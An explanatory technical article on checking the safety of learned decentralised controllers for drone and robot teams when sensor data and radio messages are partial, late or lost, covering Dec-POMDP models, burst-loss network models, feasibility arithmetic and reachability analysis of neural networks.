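# Checking the safety of learned decentralised controllers when observations are partial and messages are late

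## What a learned decentralised controller is and how late information makes it unsafe

A learned decentralised controller is a trained neural network that runs on board one machine, or agent, in a team of vehicles, drones or robots and chooses that agent's next action. Each agent has its own network, and no central computer collects the whole scene and issues orders. The network takes in the agent's sensor measurements and any messages from neighbouring agents, and outputs a velocity, a steering command or a nearby point to head for. Typical uses are search and rescue, surveillance, exploration and warehouse transport.

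Learned decentralised controllers scale better than a central planner, which has to gather data from every agent and whose work grows quickly with the size of the team. But they are hard to prove safe. A network that never caused a collision in simulation may cause one in use, where its inputs arrive late, cover only part of the scene or fail to arrive.

Researchers use the word "decentralised" differently. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of learned controllers and ways to make them safe, uses it only for teams that exchange no messages. It calls teams that exchange messages "distributed", but acknowledges that many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Here, a decentralised team is any team in which each agent chooses its own action, with or without messages.

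### How engineers build one

Engineers usually train the team's agents together, then run each one separately. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes this arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, as the most common in the field. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions in a simulator and adjusts a network's weights to raise a numerical reward, which might increase when an agent reaches a goal and decrease when it collides with something. During training, the algorithm may use the true position of everything in the simulator, along with the other agents' observations and policies. The finished policy must work without this information. One simple method, value decomposition, gives each agent a network that scores its possible actions from its own history. During training, the algorithm adds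 the scores across the team and fits the sum to the team's long-run reward. Afterwards, each agent keeps its network and takes the action with the highest score.

Decentralised controllers can also be learned by imitation. Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a single flocking network, which every agent runs, to copy a central controller with global information. Goarin, Zhou and Loianno (2026), in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning*, used imitation to train a planner that they flew on four quadrotors. Their central expert assigns ten robots to ten goals so that the total distance is smallest, then marks the next point on each robot's straight path. The network learns to predict that point using only the robot's own position,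 the relative positions of the five nearest goals and the three nearest robots, and messages from two neighbours. During training, the simulated robots gradually follow the expert's points less often and the network's more often, so the training data come to include the consequences of the network's own errors.

A learned controller can fail when the information it receives in deployment differs from what it received in training. *MAST* (2025), on a transformer controller for robot teams, describes a variant that benefited from extra information when one computer ran the whole team. When the agents ran separately, that information was missing, and the variant performed worse because its inputs no longer resembled the training data. Late messages can create a similar mismatch because, as Goarin and colleagues observe, most learning-based work assumes that messages arrive reliably.

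The number of neighbours changes in flight, but an ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed length. Graph neural networks handle this by treating each agent as a node and each communication link as an edge. In the design of Goarin and colleagues, agent i encodes its observation as a vector zᵢ of 64 numbers and exchanges vectors with its neighbours. It computes a weight for each neighbour j from the pair (zᵢ, zⱼ), scales the weights to add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors it received. This sum has the same length for any number of neighbours. A small network combines it with the agent's own encoded observation to produce a new zᵢ. Repeating the exchange L times brings in information from agents up to L links away, and another small network then converts the final zᵢ into the point the agent should head for.

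Each repetition needs another round of messages, so information from two links away is delayed by two transmissions before it has any effect. Earlier planners of this type used four or five rounds. Goarin and colleagues used only two, partly because more rounds leave the team more exposed to delay.

An agent with a partial view also needs memory, if only because a drone that flew behind a pillar a second ago is probably still there. Recurrent neural networks provide it through a hidden state, a vector that the network updates at every step:

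hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current input, W, U and b are trained weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The hidden state is a compressed history of the inputs. According to Amato, policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

Memory makes the controller harder to check. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the same observation can produce a safe action with one hidden state and a collision with another. A check must therefore cover every hidden state that a real history could produce. They prove that measuring exactly how much of that set leads to a bad action is #P-hard, like other counting problems with no known efficient solution. Because the hidden state retains information from past inputs, a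 stale message can also keep influencing actions after fresher ones have arrived.

### The formal model and the cost of solving it

The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In symbols it is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H⟩, with these parts:

- I is the set of n agents.
- S is the set of states, where one state fixes everything relevant about all agents and their surroundings. A known probability distribution gives the starting state.
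- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one from each agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a takes the team from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a) is a single reward that the whole team shares.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(o, a, s′) is the probability of the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after action a has led to s′.
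- H is the horizon, the number of steps.

A local policy πᵢ maps agent i's history, meaning its own past actions and observations, to its next action. Most of the difficulty comes from the policy not having the state s as an input. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives a small example in which two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible. Each robot observes only its own coordinates, and each attempted move may fail, leaving the robot where it was. A robot's policy must specify a move for every sequence of its own positions, without any evidence of where the other robot got stuck.

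*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows that deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a horizon smaller than the number of states. This puts it among the hardest problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for it therefore exists, and exact algorithms most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For one controller, the same problem is P-complete with a full view of the state and PSPACE-complete with a partial view. With an infinite horizon, the decentralised problem is undecidable (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied. The problem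 is easier for restricted classes, such as some in which the agents' movements and observations are independent, and can sometimes be solved in polynomial time.

A count along the lines Amato suggests shows how quickly the number of joint policies grows with the number of steps. Over three steps, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 7 possible observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Two such agents have 128² = 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, each agent has 31 histories, and the two agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

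This result concerns finding the best policy. Checking a given policy is easier because, as Bernstein and colleagues note, once the joint policy is fixed, the team amounts to a single partially observable process under a known policy, with no search over policies. The theorem therefore does not make verification hopeless. It does help explain why engineers train networks instead of solving the design problem exactly, and why the trained networks are not guaranteed to be optimal. Even an optimal policy may be unsafe, since it may allow some collisions if they enter only as a penalty in the reward, as Garg and colleagues warn.

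### Four defects of information

In the standard Dec-POMDP, each observation arrives in the step it belongs to. The model can therefore represent a limited view directly, but it must be extended to represent late sensor readings, late messages and lost messages. These four problems are easy to confuse because each can leave a controller with a wrong position for a neighbour, but they need different remedies.

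In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that collide when their centres come within 0.30 m of each other. The controller tries to keep them 0.70 m apart, which leaves a margin of 0.40 m. Dividing this margin by the drones' relative speed gives the maximum age of position data that the margin can absorb. For two drones closing on each other at 4 metres per second, that is 0.1 seconds. The researchers offer this division as a scaling argument, not a guarantee.

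Suppose first that A's sensor reading is late. Its camera software takes 0.15 s to turn an image into a position, so the controller acts on a distance that is already 0.6 m too large. This delay does not involve the radio. In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) specify that an agent has all its own actions up to the previous step, but only observations made at least k steps ago, where k can differ between agents. From its own past actions, the controller can estimate how far A itself has moved since the image was taken.

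When A's view is limited, its camera may be fast and its picture correct, but the picture does not show B because B is behind a pillar. Faster processing would not reveal B, but a message from B or a memory of where B disappeared would help.

A message is late if the situation it describes has changed by the time it reaches A. For example, B measures its position, transmits it, and then turns towards A's path. The message arrives 0.3 s later, and A steers around a place that B has left. Safety depends on the message's age, which is counted from when B took the measurement, not from when the message arrived. Delays in B's sensors and waiting for a turn to transmit both add to this age. In the swarm that Mikołajczyk and colleagues simulated, agents share one channel in slots of 5 milliseconds, so with 100 agents a position can be half a second old before the next one replaces it.

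If interference destroys the message about the turn instead, A has only B's previous message, which keeps getting older until a later one gets through. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (2026) models these two cases separately, with a random delay on each link for messages that arrive and no new information from a sender whose packets drop out. A also can't tell from silence whether B has flown out of range, lost power, or is right in front of it with a bad radio link. A test that adds a constant delay to every message covers only one of these four defects.

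### Why checks for a single machine do not carry over

Methods for checking one learned controller on one machine have improved considerably. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that the most mature methods check whether the network ever picks a forbidden action for some small region of inputs. These methods leave out the closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation and individually harmless errors can add up to a collision many steps later. Other methods include the loop but require much more computation. Both kinds of method are harder to apply to teams of controllers.

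The size of the joint state is the most obvious obstacle. The quadrotor model of Goarin and colleagues describes one drone with 13 numbers, so ten drones need 130. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals would give 10¹³ cells for one drone and 10¹³⁰ for the team. Researchers therefore often analyse agents in pairs, but Garg and colleagues caution that pairwise guarantees need not hold for the whole team. For example, an agent that manoeuvres to avoid one neighbour may move into the path of another.

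A neighbour with its own learned controller also reacts to A's changes of course, whereas a check on a single machine can treat other traffic as obstacles that hold their speed or at least stay within fixed limits. If two machines running the same network reach a narrow gap together, both may brake, and then both may accelerate because the other has braked. When messages are late, each machine spends longer responding to a move that the other has already reversed.

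The communication graph changes as agents move in and out of range, and a proof for one arrangement of links covers only that arrangement. In 2023 Garg and colleagues reported that existing neural network verifiers could not handle graph neural networks. In 2026 Marzari and colleagues still listed multi-agent systems among the open challenges.

The hardest of these problems to catch is when two agents have conflicting information about the same moment, because neither can see anything wrong. Suppose the agent nearer the goal has right of way. If A has an old position for B, and B has an old position for A, the rule can give both of them priority. The safety filter of Mikołajczyk and colleagues contains a rule of this kind. It divides the permitted closing speed between two drones, with up to three quarters for the one nearer the goal, and the shares add up to one when both positions are exact.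 With stale positions, both drones could take three quarters, and the pair could then close at 1.5 times the speed the filter's condition allows. Controllers without neural networks can have the same problem. *Robust MADER* (2023), which uses a conventional drone planner, notes that late messages can defeat the procedure by which independently planning drones keep their trajectories apart. Delay can also cause problems when robots exchange no messages. In *CHORUS* (2026), where robots run separate copies of one policy, large differences in network latency put the robots out of step and carry their behaviour away from the training data.

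*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) uses the control theory term "information structure" for "who knows what and when". Checking each agent separately does not capture this structure. Marzari and Marchesini extend their own method to teams by counting a violation whenever at least one agent breaks its individual rule, which lets them analyse the agents separately and keeps the computation manageable. But agents can collide even when none of them breaks a rule, because two actions can each be reasonable given what that agent had received and still cause a collision together.

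### Four kinds of safety work

Verification uses the trained networks and an explicit model of the agents, sensors, radio links and surroundings to compute whether any permitted starting state and delay can lead to a violation. Barrier-function certification uses a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, together with a proof that the controller never lets it fall below zero. Run-time correction replaces a proposed action whenever the model shows that the action could lead to a violation. Testing runs the controller many times, often with deliberately injected delays and losses, and counts the violations.

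Testing can expose failures but, as Marzari and colleagues stress, it cannot rule them out. Of the methods they compared, Garg and colleagues judged that only run-time correction had guarantees that held in both theory and practice. Learned barrier functions and reinforcement learning with explicit safety constraints had guarantees only in theory, and plain reinforcement learning had none. This ranking seems to overrate run-time correction for teams with late messages, because the usual barrier-based filter assumes that neighbours' positions are exact. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues gave their filter sufficiently stale positions, simulated drones collided, although they had not collided when the positions were fresh.

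## Writing down the reference model and the safety claim

All four kinds of safety work rest on assumptions. The swarm's safety filter, for example, relied on exact positions for the neighbours. Safety work therefore starts with a reference model and a safety claim. The model explicitly describes the agents, their sensors, the network and the surroundings, and the claim states what must never happen in that model. A reviewer who doubts the result can then point to the assumption that looks wrong.

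### What the model has to contain

Suppose two drones fly towards each other along a dark corridor that is too narrow for them to pass. Their cameras show nothing, so each drone's only information about the other comes by radio.

The agent dynamics describe how each drone moves in response to its commands. In the corridor, a position, a speed and the hardest braking the motors can deliver are enough. For more general vehicles, Yang, Yu and Ozay (2025), in *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication*, use a common linear form:

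xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Here xₜ is the agent's state, uₜ is its action, A and B are known matrices, and wₜ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value in a fixed set. A safety proof has to hold for every disturbance in that set, but not for stronger ones outside it.

For each sensor, the model gives the range, the largest error and the age of a reading when the controller receives it. These ages can differ within a single observation, because an agent usually has its own state almost at once and the states of others later. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (2025) therefore gives every observed object its own delay distribution instead of using one number per agent.

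The uncontrolled surroundings include people, other vehicles and anything else that moves independently of the team. Nobody can predict their movements exactly, so the model usually sets limits on them. For example, a pedestrian in the model might be able to turn at any moment but move no faster than 2 m/s. A lower limit makes the proof easier but the result less useful, because the proof doesn't cover anyone who exceeds the limit, such as a person who runs.

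The model should also include the controller, both the neural network and the ordinary code around it. That code determines what input the network receives before the first message arrives, and whether a late message can overwrite a newer one. Two teams with identical trained weights can behave differently if this code differs.

### Models of delay and loss

For safety, the most important output of a network model is the message age. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (Agarwal, Asija and colleagues, 2025) tracks it for agents that request measurements from a cloud server. The age grows by one step at each time step until a newer measurement arrives, then drops to the age of that measurement.

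Researchers mostly combine a few standard models:

- **Fixed delay.** Every message arrives exactly k steps after the sender sent it.
- **Bounded delay.** The latest information about a neighbour can have any age up to a delay bound, written δ. The model contains no probabilities, so a proof has to cover every possible sequence of ages.
- **Random delay.** Each message's delay comes from a probability distribution, with or without an upper limit.
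- **Independent loss.** The network drops each message with the same probability, whatever happened to the message before.
- **Burst loss.** Losses cluster, so that after one loss the next message is more likely to disappear too.

The simplest combination is a fixed delay with independent loss. *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses it even for an overtaking manoeuvre in which message timing determines whether the vehicles collide. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) combines random and bounded delay by allowing any distribution of delays between one step and a fixed maximum. It also assumes that observations are used in the order they were made, but real networks do not always preserve that order.

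Agarwal and colleagues model the network and the server together as a single queue. In each step, the server finishes the message at the front with a fixed probability. The average age of information in this model is high when agents send rarely, because little new information arrives, and also when they send so often that messages pile up in the queue. The reference model should therefore include the sending rate, and an engineer cannot treat the delay as a fixed property of the radio. Delays can also grow with the density of robots. The real networks in these experiments included WiFi with five to fifty agents and cellular links with round trips between 0.07 and 0.83 seconds, so a delay measured on one network is a poor guide to the delay on another.

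The usual model of burst loss is the Gilbert–Elliott model, which puts each link in either a good or a bad state. In its simplest form, every message gets through in the good state and none in the bad state. After each message, a good link turns bad with probability b, and a bad link recovers with probability r. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, gives the long-run loss rate L and the mean burst length B (in his paper b is called p):

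L = b / (b + r)  and  B = 1 / r

Solving for the two probabilities gives r = 1/B and b = Lr/(1 − L). For a loss rate L of 10% and an average burst length B of five messages, r is 0.2 and b is about 0.022.

If losses are independent, the probability that the network loses five given consecutive messages is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. In the burst model, the link must be in the bad state for the first message, which has probability 0.1, and stay there for the next four, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.041. This is about 4,000 times as high, but an engineer who measures only the average loss would miss the difference because the average is the same in both networks.

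The burst model is usually closer to reality. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a study of remote surgery, reports that severe loss on wireless networks often comes in bursts. It uses a four-state version of the Gilbert–Elliott model that earlier researchers validated for WiFi and LTE, with a distribution of burst lengths that includes occasional very long bursts. It models a complete loss of contact separately, as an event that any packet can trigger. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) found that bursts also make sending everything twice less effective, because both copies tend to fall into the same burst.

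Some studies describe their network model in enough detail for a reader to judge it. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a benchmark for teams that divide up tasks, specifies a delay of 0.04 ± 0.01 seconds and a separate Gilbert–Elliott process for each direction of each link. It fixes the correlation between successive link states at 0.8, so raising the loss rate also lengthens the bursts of lost messages, from an average of about 5.6 messages at 10% loss to ten at 50%. Messages that announce an intended movement so that other robots can avoid a collision may be late but are never lost. The benchmark's collision counts therefore don't measure how the robots would fare without these messages, which matter most for safety.

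### Turning a delayed system into an undelayed one

Most analysis tools require the Markov property, which means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A team with delayed messages lacks this property if the state contains only the agents' positions and speeds, because a message in transit will influence an agent several steps later. The standard solution is to add everything in transit to the state.

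For a single agent whose observations are always Δ steps late, *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) forms the new state from the last observed state and the Δ actions taken since then, so the set of states grows from S to S × A^Δ. With 10,000 states, five actions and a delay of three steps, there are 10,000 × 5³ = 1.25 million new states. Each further step of delay multiplies that number by five. For a team of ten such agents, each further step multiplies it by the number of joint actions, 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

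Commands can also be late. A drone's motors might carry out an action k steps after the neural network chose it, with pending actions held in a buffer. Sintes and colleagues trace the treatment of such delays for single agents to Bertsekas in 1987 and to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht in 2003. They prove a stronger result for teams, that a k-step action delay in a Dec-POMDP is equivalent to a k-step observation delay. In both cases, the agent chooses the action for a given step from its own earlier actions and from observations at least k steps old, so the same policies are possible and they produce every trajectory with the same probability. If an agent has both delays, they add up, so an analyst can replace three steps of camera delay and two steps of motor delay with five steps of camera delay.

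The proof assumes that the buffer releases actions in order and that both versions start with the same information, so a drone with late motors begins with a buffer that its policy has already filled. It also assumes that no agent observes another agent's pending actions. This seems to exclude teams that broadcast their planned trajectories, as the drones in *Robust MADER* do, because a planned trajectory reveals what the sender is about to do.

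Variable delays require a more complex state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) handles any random delay up to a maximum, but the state must then include sets of observations with their timestamps and delays, so the state and observation spaces grow exponentially. If the delay has no maximum, the queue has no fixed length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025), where observations arrive only at random times, the list of actions in the state grows until the next observation resets it.

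Burst loss creates the same difficulty. At ten messages a second, the link in the worked example would lose more than 30 messages in a row about once an hour, and a run of losses can be any length. An analyst can cap the queue at some length and require a simple, trusted fallback controller to take over during any longer silence. Otherwise the result can only be probabilistic.

In methods that treat positions as real numbers, the message queue increases the number of dimensions rather than the number of states. The joint state of ten quadrotors has 130 numbers, and storing the last four positions that each one broadcast adds 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 more, which nearly doubles the size of the problem. Recording which messages reached which receivers would increase it further.

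### Formal models with late messages

*Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes messages in transit in its formal model. This model, a delayed-communication partially observable Markov game (DeComm-POMG), is a tuple (N, S, A, O, R, P, M, D, ρ, γ, φ). The agents N, states S, actions A, observations O, rewards R and transition probabilities P have the same roles as in a Dec-POMDP, although a game can give each agent its own reward. M contains the messages, ρ is the distribution of starting states, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

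D and φ describe the delays. For each link from agent j to agent i, the set Dⱼᵢ contains the possible delays, and φⱼᵢ governs which one occurs. A message sent at step t with delay d arrives at step t + d. If several messages from one sender arrive in the same step, the receiver keeps the most recent. The agents do not observe or affect the delays.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding a message buffer Bₜ to the state makes this an ordinary undelayed system. Write the larger state as s̃ₜ = (sₜ, Bₜ), and let uₜ stand for all the actions and outgoing messages of step t. Then

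Pr(s̃ₜ₊₁ | s̃₀, …, s̃ₜ, u₀, …, uₜ) = Pr(s̃ₜ₊₁ | s̃ₜ, uₜ)

The next physical state depends only on the present one and the actions. The delays follow their own Markov process, and any hidden state of that process is already part of sₜ. The next buffer is a fixed function of the present buffer, the new messages and the new delays. Each agent receives the same observations and messages as before, so a given controller behaves identically in the original and enlarged systems, and a safety result for one applies to the other.

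The model has two gaps that matter for safety. First, it assumes that delays are bounded and every message eventually arrives. The experiments make the same assumption. In them, Gao and colleagues trained controllers that performed better than earlier ones under delays of one to five steps. The same argument should cover lost messages if a delay can also take the value "never" and sₜ includes the good or bad state of each link. Second, the rule for keeping the newest message applies only within a single step. A message sent at step 3 might arrive at step 4, and an older one sent at step 2 might arrive at step 5 and give the receiver an outdated position. If the real software discards messages older than one it has already received, the model should too.

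*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) presents a semi-decentralised POMDP (SDec-POMDP) with a private memory for each agent and a shared memory called the blackboard. A random variable gives the time until each agent can next share information. When that time is zero, the agent exchanges its history with the blackboard and follows a joint policy. Otherwise it acts on its private memory. The distribution of this time can depend on the state and the actions, so the model can represent a jammed area or a link that works only at close range. The DeComm-POMG excludes such effects because its delays do not depend on what the agents do.

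Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that the SDec-POMDP is equivalent to k-step delayed communication, in which each agent at step t knows its own complete history and everyone else's up to step t − k. To represent a delay of any length k, the team writes everything on the blackboard immediately, but each agent can read only entries that are at least k steps old. The proof of the converse sets k to zero, so it does not show that every semi-decentralised team matches a team with some particular positive delay.

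Finding the best policy for an SDec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, as it is for a Dec-POMDP. Occasional communication can greatly improve the result. In one example, an aircraft and a ship must collect a patient together on a four-by-four grid and deliver the patient to a hospital. They can share information only when one has arrived and the other is one cell away. Over seven steps, the best expected reward is 3.27 without sharing, 6.36 with this limited sharing and 6.62 with full sharing. Over six steps, it is about 3.2 in all three cases, so an evaluation of that length would have shown almost no benefit from communication.

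### Two kinds of safety claim

A worst-case claim could read: "From every permitted starting state, for every permitted disturbance and every sequence of message ages up to δ, no two agents ever come within 1 m of each other." A probabilistic claim could read: "From the stated distribution of starting states, the probability of at least one violation within 60 seconds is below p."

The worst-case claim does not cover messages older than δ. The guarantee of *Robust MADER*, for instance, holds only if each drone checks a new trajectory against late messages for at least as long as the longest delay in the network. The planner does not address complete communication drops. A worst-case claim is also false if safety fails under any sequence of delays that the claim covers, even one that would occur only once in a thousand years.

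The probabilistic claim is only as accurate as the distributions it assumes. When messages are lost in bursts, choosing the wrong distribution can put the violation probability off by a factor of thousands. This probability is also an average, so it can be low even when some situations are very dangerous. If one flight in a thousand starts in a configuration that always ends in a collision, and all other flights are safe, the violation probability is only 0.1%. The horizon also matters, because a violation probability of 0.1% per flight means a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent flights.

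An analyst can combine the two by proving the worst-case claim up to δ and then using the network model to bound the probability that any message age exceeds δ during the horizon. The probability of a violation is at most this bound. Suppose agents send ten messages a second, each taking 0.04 seconds to arrive. A δ of 0.64 seconds then covers any five losses in a row. With independent losses of 10%, a run of six or more occurs on a given link about once in 1,850 minutes, so the proof supports a strong claim. In the burst model with the same average loss, such runs occur about four times a minute, so the same proof supports almost no claim.

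### Whether any controller could meet the claim

Before checking a particular controller, we should find out whether any controller could succeed. For the two drones in the corridor, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose each drone flies at v = 5 m/s and can brake at a = 4 m/s², and the claim requires them to stay at least D = 1 m apart.

Each drone needs v²/2a = 3.125 m to stop, so the two together need 6.25 m. If their information is always current, they must start braking while they are at least 7.25 m apart to leave 1 m between them when they stop.

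Now suppose each message is 0.4 seconds old. A drone has its own current position but its neighbour's position from 0.4 seconds ago, and the neighbour has since come 2 m closer. The measured gap is 2 m too large, so both drones have to brake when it reaches 9.25 m. The message must also have left while the drones were within radio range of each other. Both drones have been moving since then, so they were 4 m further apart when the sender transmitted it, at 11.25 m. In general, the radio range R has to satisfy

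R ≥ D + v²/a + 2vδ

With a range of 8 m, this leaves 0.75 m for the delay. The drones close at 10 m/s, so the delay can be at most 0.075 seconds. If it is longer, training cannot help, because the drones are already too close to stop when the first message arrives. They could fly more slowly until then. With the same range and messages 0.4 seconds old, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 3.9 m/s.

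The interval between messages uses up the same margin. If each drone transmits every 0.1 seconds, the first message within range may not be sent until 0.1 seconds after the drones come into range. By then they may be 1 m closer, which is more than the 0.75 m available, so the claim fails even if transmission takes no time. Covering five consecutive losses, with the δ of 0.64 seconds from the earlier example, would require a range of 13.65 m.

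These figures are optimistic for the corridor. They leave out position errors, the time the controller takes to compute an action and the time the motors take to respond. They also assume that both drones brake. If only one receives a message in time, it can stop, but the other will still fly into it. In open space the requirement could be less strict, since the drones could swerve.

### The same question for larger systems

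With more agents and more dimensions, the arithmetic becomes an optimisation problem. Yang and colleagues consider controllers in which each action is a weighted sum of the agent's own past measurements and those received from other agents. They assume a fixed worst-case latency of ℓ steps on each link. An agent cannot use a neighbour's measurement that is less than ℓ steps old, so the weight on every such measurement must be zero. Safety requires all states and actions to stay within given limits for a fixed number of steps, for every starting state, disturbance and measurement error in the given sets.

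Searching for the weights directly is a non-convex problem, so a solver can fail to find a solution that exists. Yang and colleagues use system level synthesis, which instead searches over how each disturbance can affect later states and actions. The latency limits then become linear constraints if they satisfy a condition called quadratic invariance. According to Yang and colleagues, they often do when the communication links follow the physical links between agents, as in a vehicle platoon. The search for a safe controller is then convex, and a solver can establish when no safe controller of this form exists.

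In the experiments, mostly with two simulated vehicles over ten steps, whether the vehicles needed to exchange messages depended on their sensors. When each vehicle could measure its own position, a controller without messages was sufficient. When one vehicle could measure only its position relative to the other, no linear controller without messages could do the task. The same was true when one vehicle measured only the horizontal coordinates of both and the other only the vertical ones. In that last case, the method found a controller that needed four messages in total without delay and 14 with a delay of two steps. These counts may not be minimal, because the method minimises an approximation to the number of messages.

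A negative answer from this method applies only to linear controllers. A neural network can respond in ways that no fixed weighted sum can, so it might succeed where every linear controller fails. Still, if no linear controller can do a task without messages, a network that has to do it without them deserves suspicion.

In *Communication-aware Synthesis of Safe Controllers for Discrete-Time Linear Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) remove the limit on the number of steps. They compute a robust safety invariant set, a set of states that the team never leaves once inside, as long as the disturbances stay within a stated bound. Each agent exchanges its state and action only with its direct neighbours, and estimates the states of agents between two and k links away.

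The method calculates how much estimation error reduces the safety margin. A limit on how fast the distant agents can change their actions bounds the error in estimating those actions, and therefore the error in the estimated states. Multiplying the bound on the state error by a bound on the controller's influence on the motion gives the largest displacement that wrong estimates can cause in one step. Liu and colleagues subtract this displacement, and the largest effect of the other agent's next action, from the permitted difference between two agents. In their example with five agents, the permitted difference between agents 5 and 2 is 6.75. Subtracting 0.49 for the estimation error and 1.19 for the other agent's action leaves about 5.07. If a solver can find a controller that satisfies the resulting matrix inequalities, the team stays safe for all time. If it can't, a safe controller may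 still exist, because the inequalities are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

Liu and colleagues assume that communication delay within each time step is negligible, so their result covers missing information but not late messages. Delay could perhaps be treated as another estimation error, since a neighbour can move only a limited distance in δ seconds, but their proof does not do this.

A more basic problem is that the convex sets in both methods cannot generally describe collision avoidance. The tasks of Yang and colleagues require vehicles to stay close together, and Liu and colleagues also put an upper limit on the difference between agents. Avoiding collisions requires agents to stay apart, which leaves a hole in the middle of the set of safe relative positions, so the set is not convex. The methods can still help where agents keep a fixed order. In a platoon, for example, "the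 follower stays at least 1 m behind the leader" is a single linear inequality. They can also keep agents apart in a formation if the state measures each agent's distance from its assigned place. They do not establish that drones will avoid collisions when they may pass each other on any side.

### Checking the model against network logs

A useful log records, for every message, the sender, a sequence number, the time of the measurement and the time of arrival at each receiver. Gaps in the sequence numbers show which messages were lost. The difference between the two times gives the delay, but only if the clocks on both machines agree. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning for Multirotors* (2023) has each drone broadcast the times at which it started and finished planning, so that the others can estimate the delay. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) avoids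 synchronised clocks by measuring the round trip on a single clock. The round trip takes at least as long as the one-way delay, so it can safely replace that delay in a worst-case bound, but it is too pessimistic for estimating the delay's distribution.

The loss rate and mean burst length from the log give r and b for the Gilbert–Elliott model. The analyst should then compare the full distribution of burst lengths in the log with the one the model predicts. If the average burst is five messages long, the model predicts that about 1% of bursts will be longer than 20 messages. If 5% of the bursts in the log are that long, the model underestimates how often long silences occur, and the analyst needs a model with more states or a heavier-tailed distribution of burst lengths.

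For a worst-case claim, the log should record the largest message age in each flight, with the number of agents, distances and sending rates expected in use. A log with no age above δ does not prove that δ is a bound. If 300 independent flights contain no such age, one could still occur in up to about 1% of flights, at 95% confidence. Counting messages instead of flights would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the same burst affects neighbouring messages and they are therefore not independent.

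Engineers who test a controller on an emulated network also need to log how that network behaves. Bouazizi examined a widely used Linux tool for emulating bad networks, as configured for a study of mobile AI traffic. One profile had a nominal loss of 1%, but the software passed this number to the Gilbert–Elliott model as the probability of entering the bad state, which gives an expected loss of 2.78%. Another setting specified 0.1% loss with some correlation between losses, but the algorithm produced no losses in ten million draws, so a controller could pass a test with that setting without losing a message. Random variation in the delay also reordered packets. In measurements that Bouazizi cites, between 53% and 66% of packets arrived out of order. Bouazizi recommends reporting the delays, losses, burst lengths and reordering that the emulated network actually produced, as well as its settings.

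## Computing which states the networks can reach

Even if the two corridor drones fly slowly enough for a safe controller to exist, an engineer must still show that the networks on board form a safe controller. Reachability analysis does this by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from the permitted starting states. If no state in this set violates the safety claim, the claim holds in the reference model.

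The exact set of reachable states is usually impractical to compute for a neural network, so most tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. A proof that uses the larger set is still valid, but a failed proof is harder to interpret because the violation may lie in states the drones never reach.

### Turning a network into constraints

The hidden neurons of many controllers are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, x, and outputs y = max(0, x). If x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear inequalities and one on/off variable z describe the neuron exactly:

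y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uz,  y ≤ x − l(1 − z),  z ∈ {0, 1}

Setting z to 1 forces y = x, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. A whole network becomes a long list of such inequalities. Combined with linear dynamics and a linear description of the unsafe states, they form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A solver then either finds a violation or shows that there is none. Two networks with 40 hidden neurons each can have up to 2⁸⁰ on/off patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns without trying them, but the worst-case time is still exponential.

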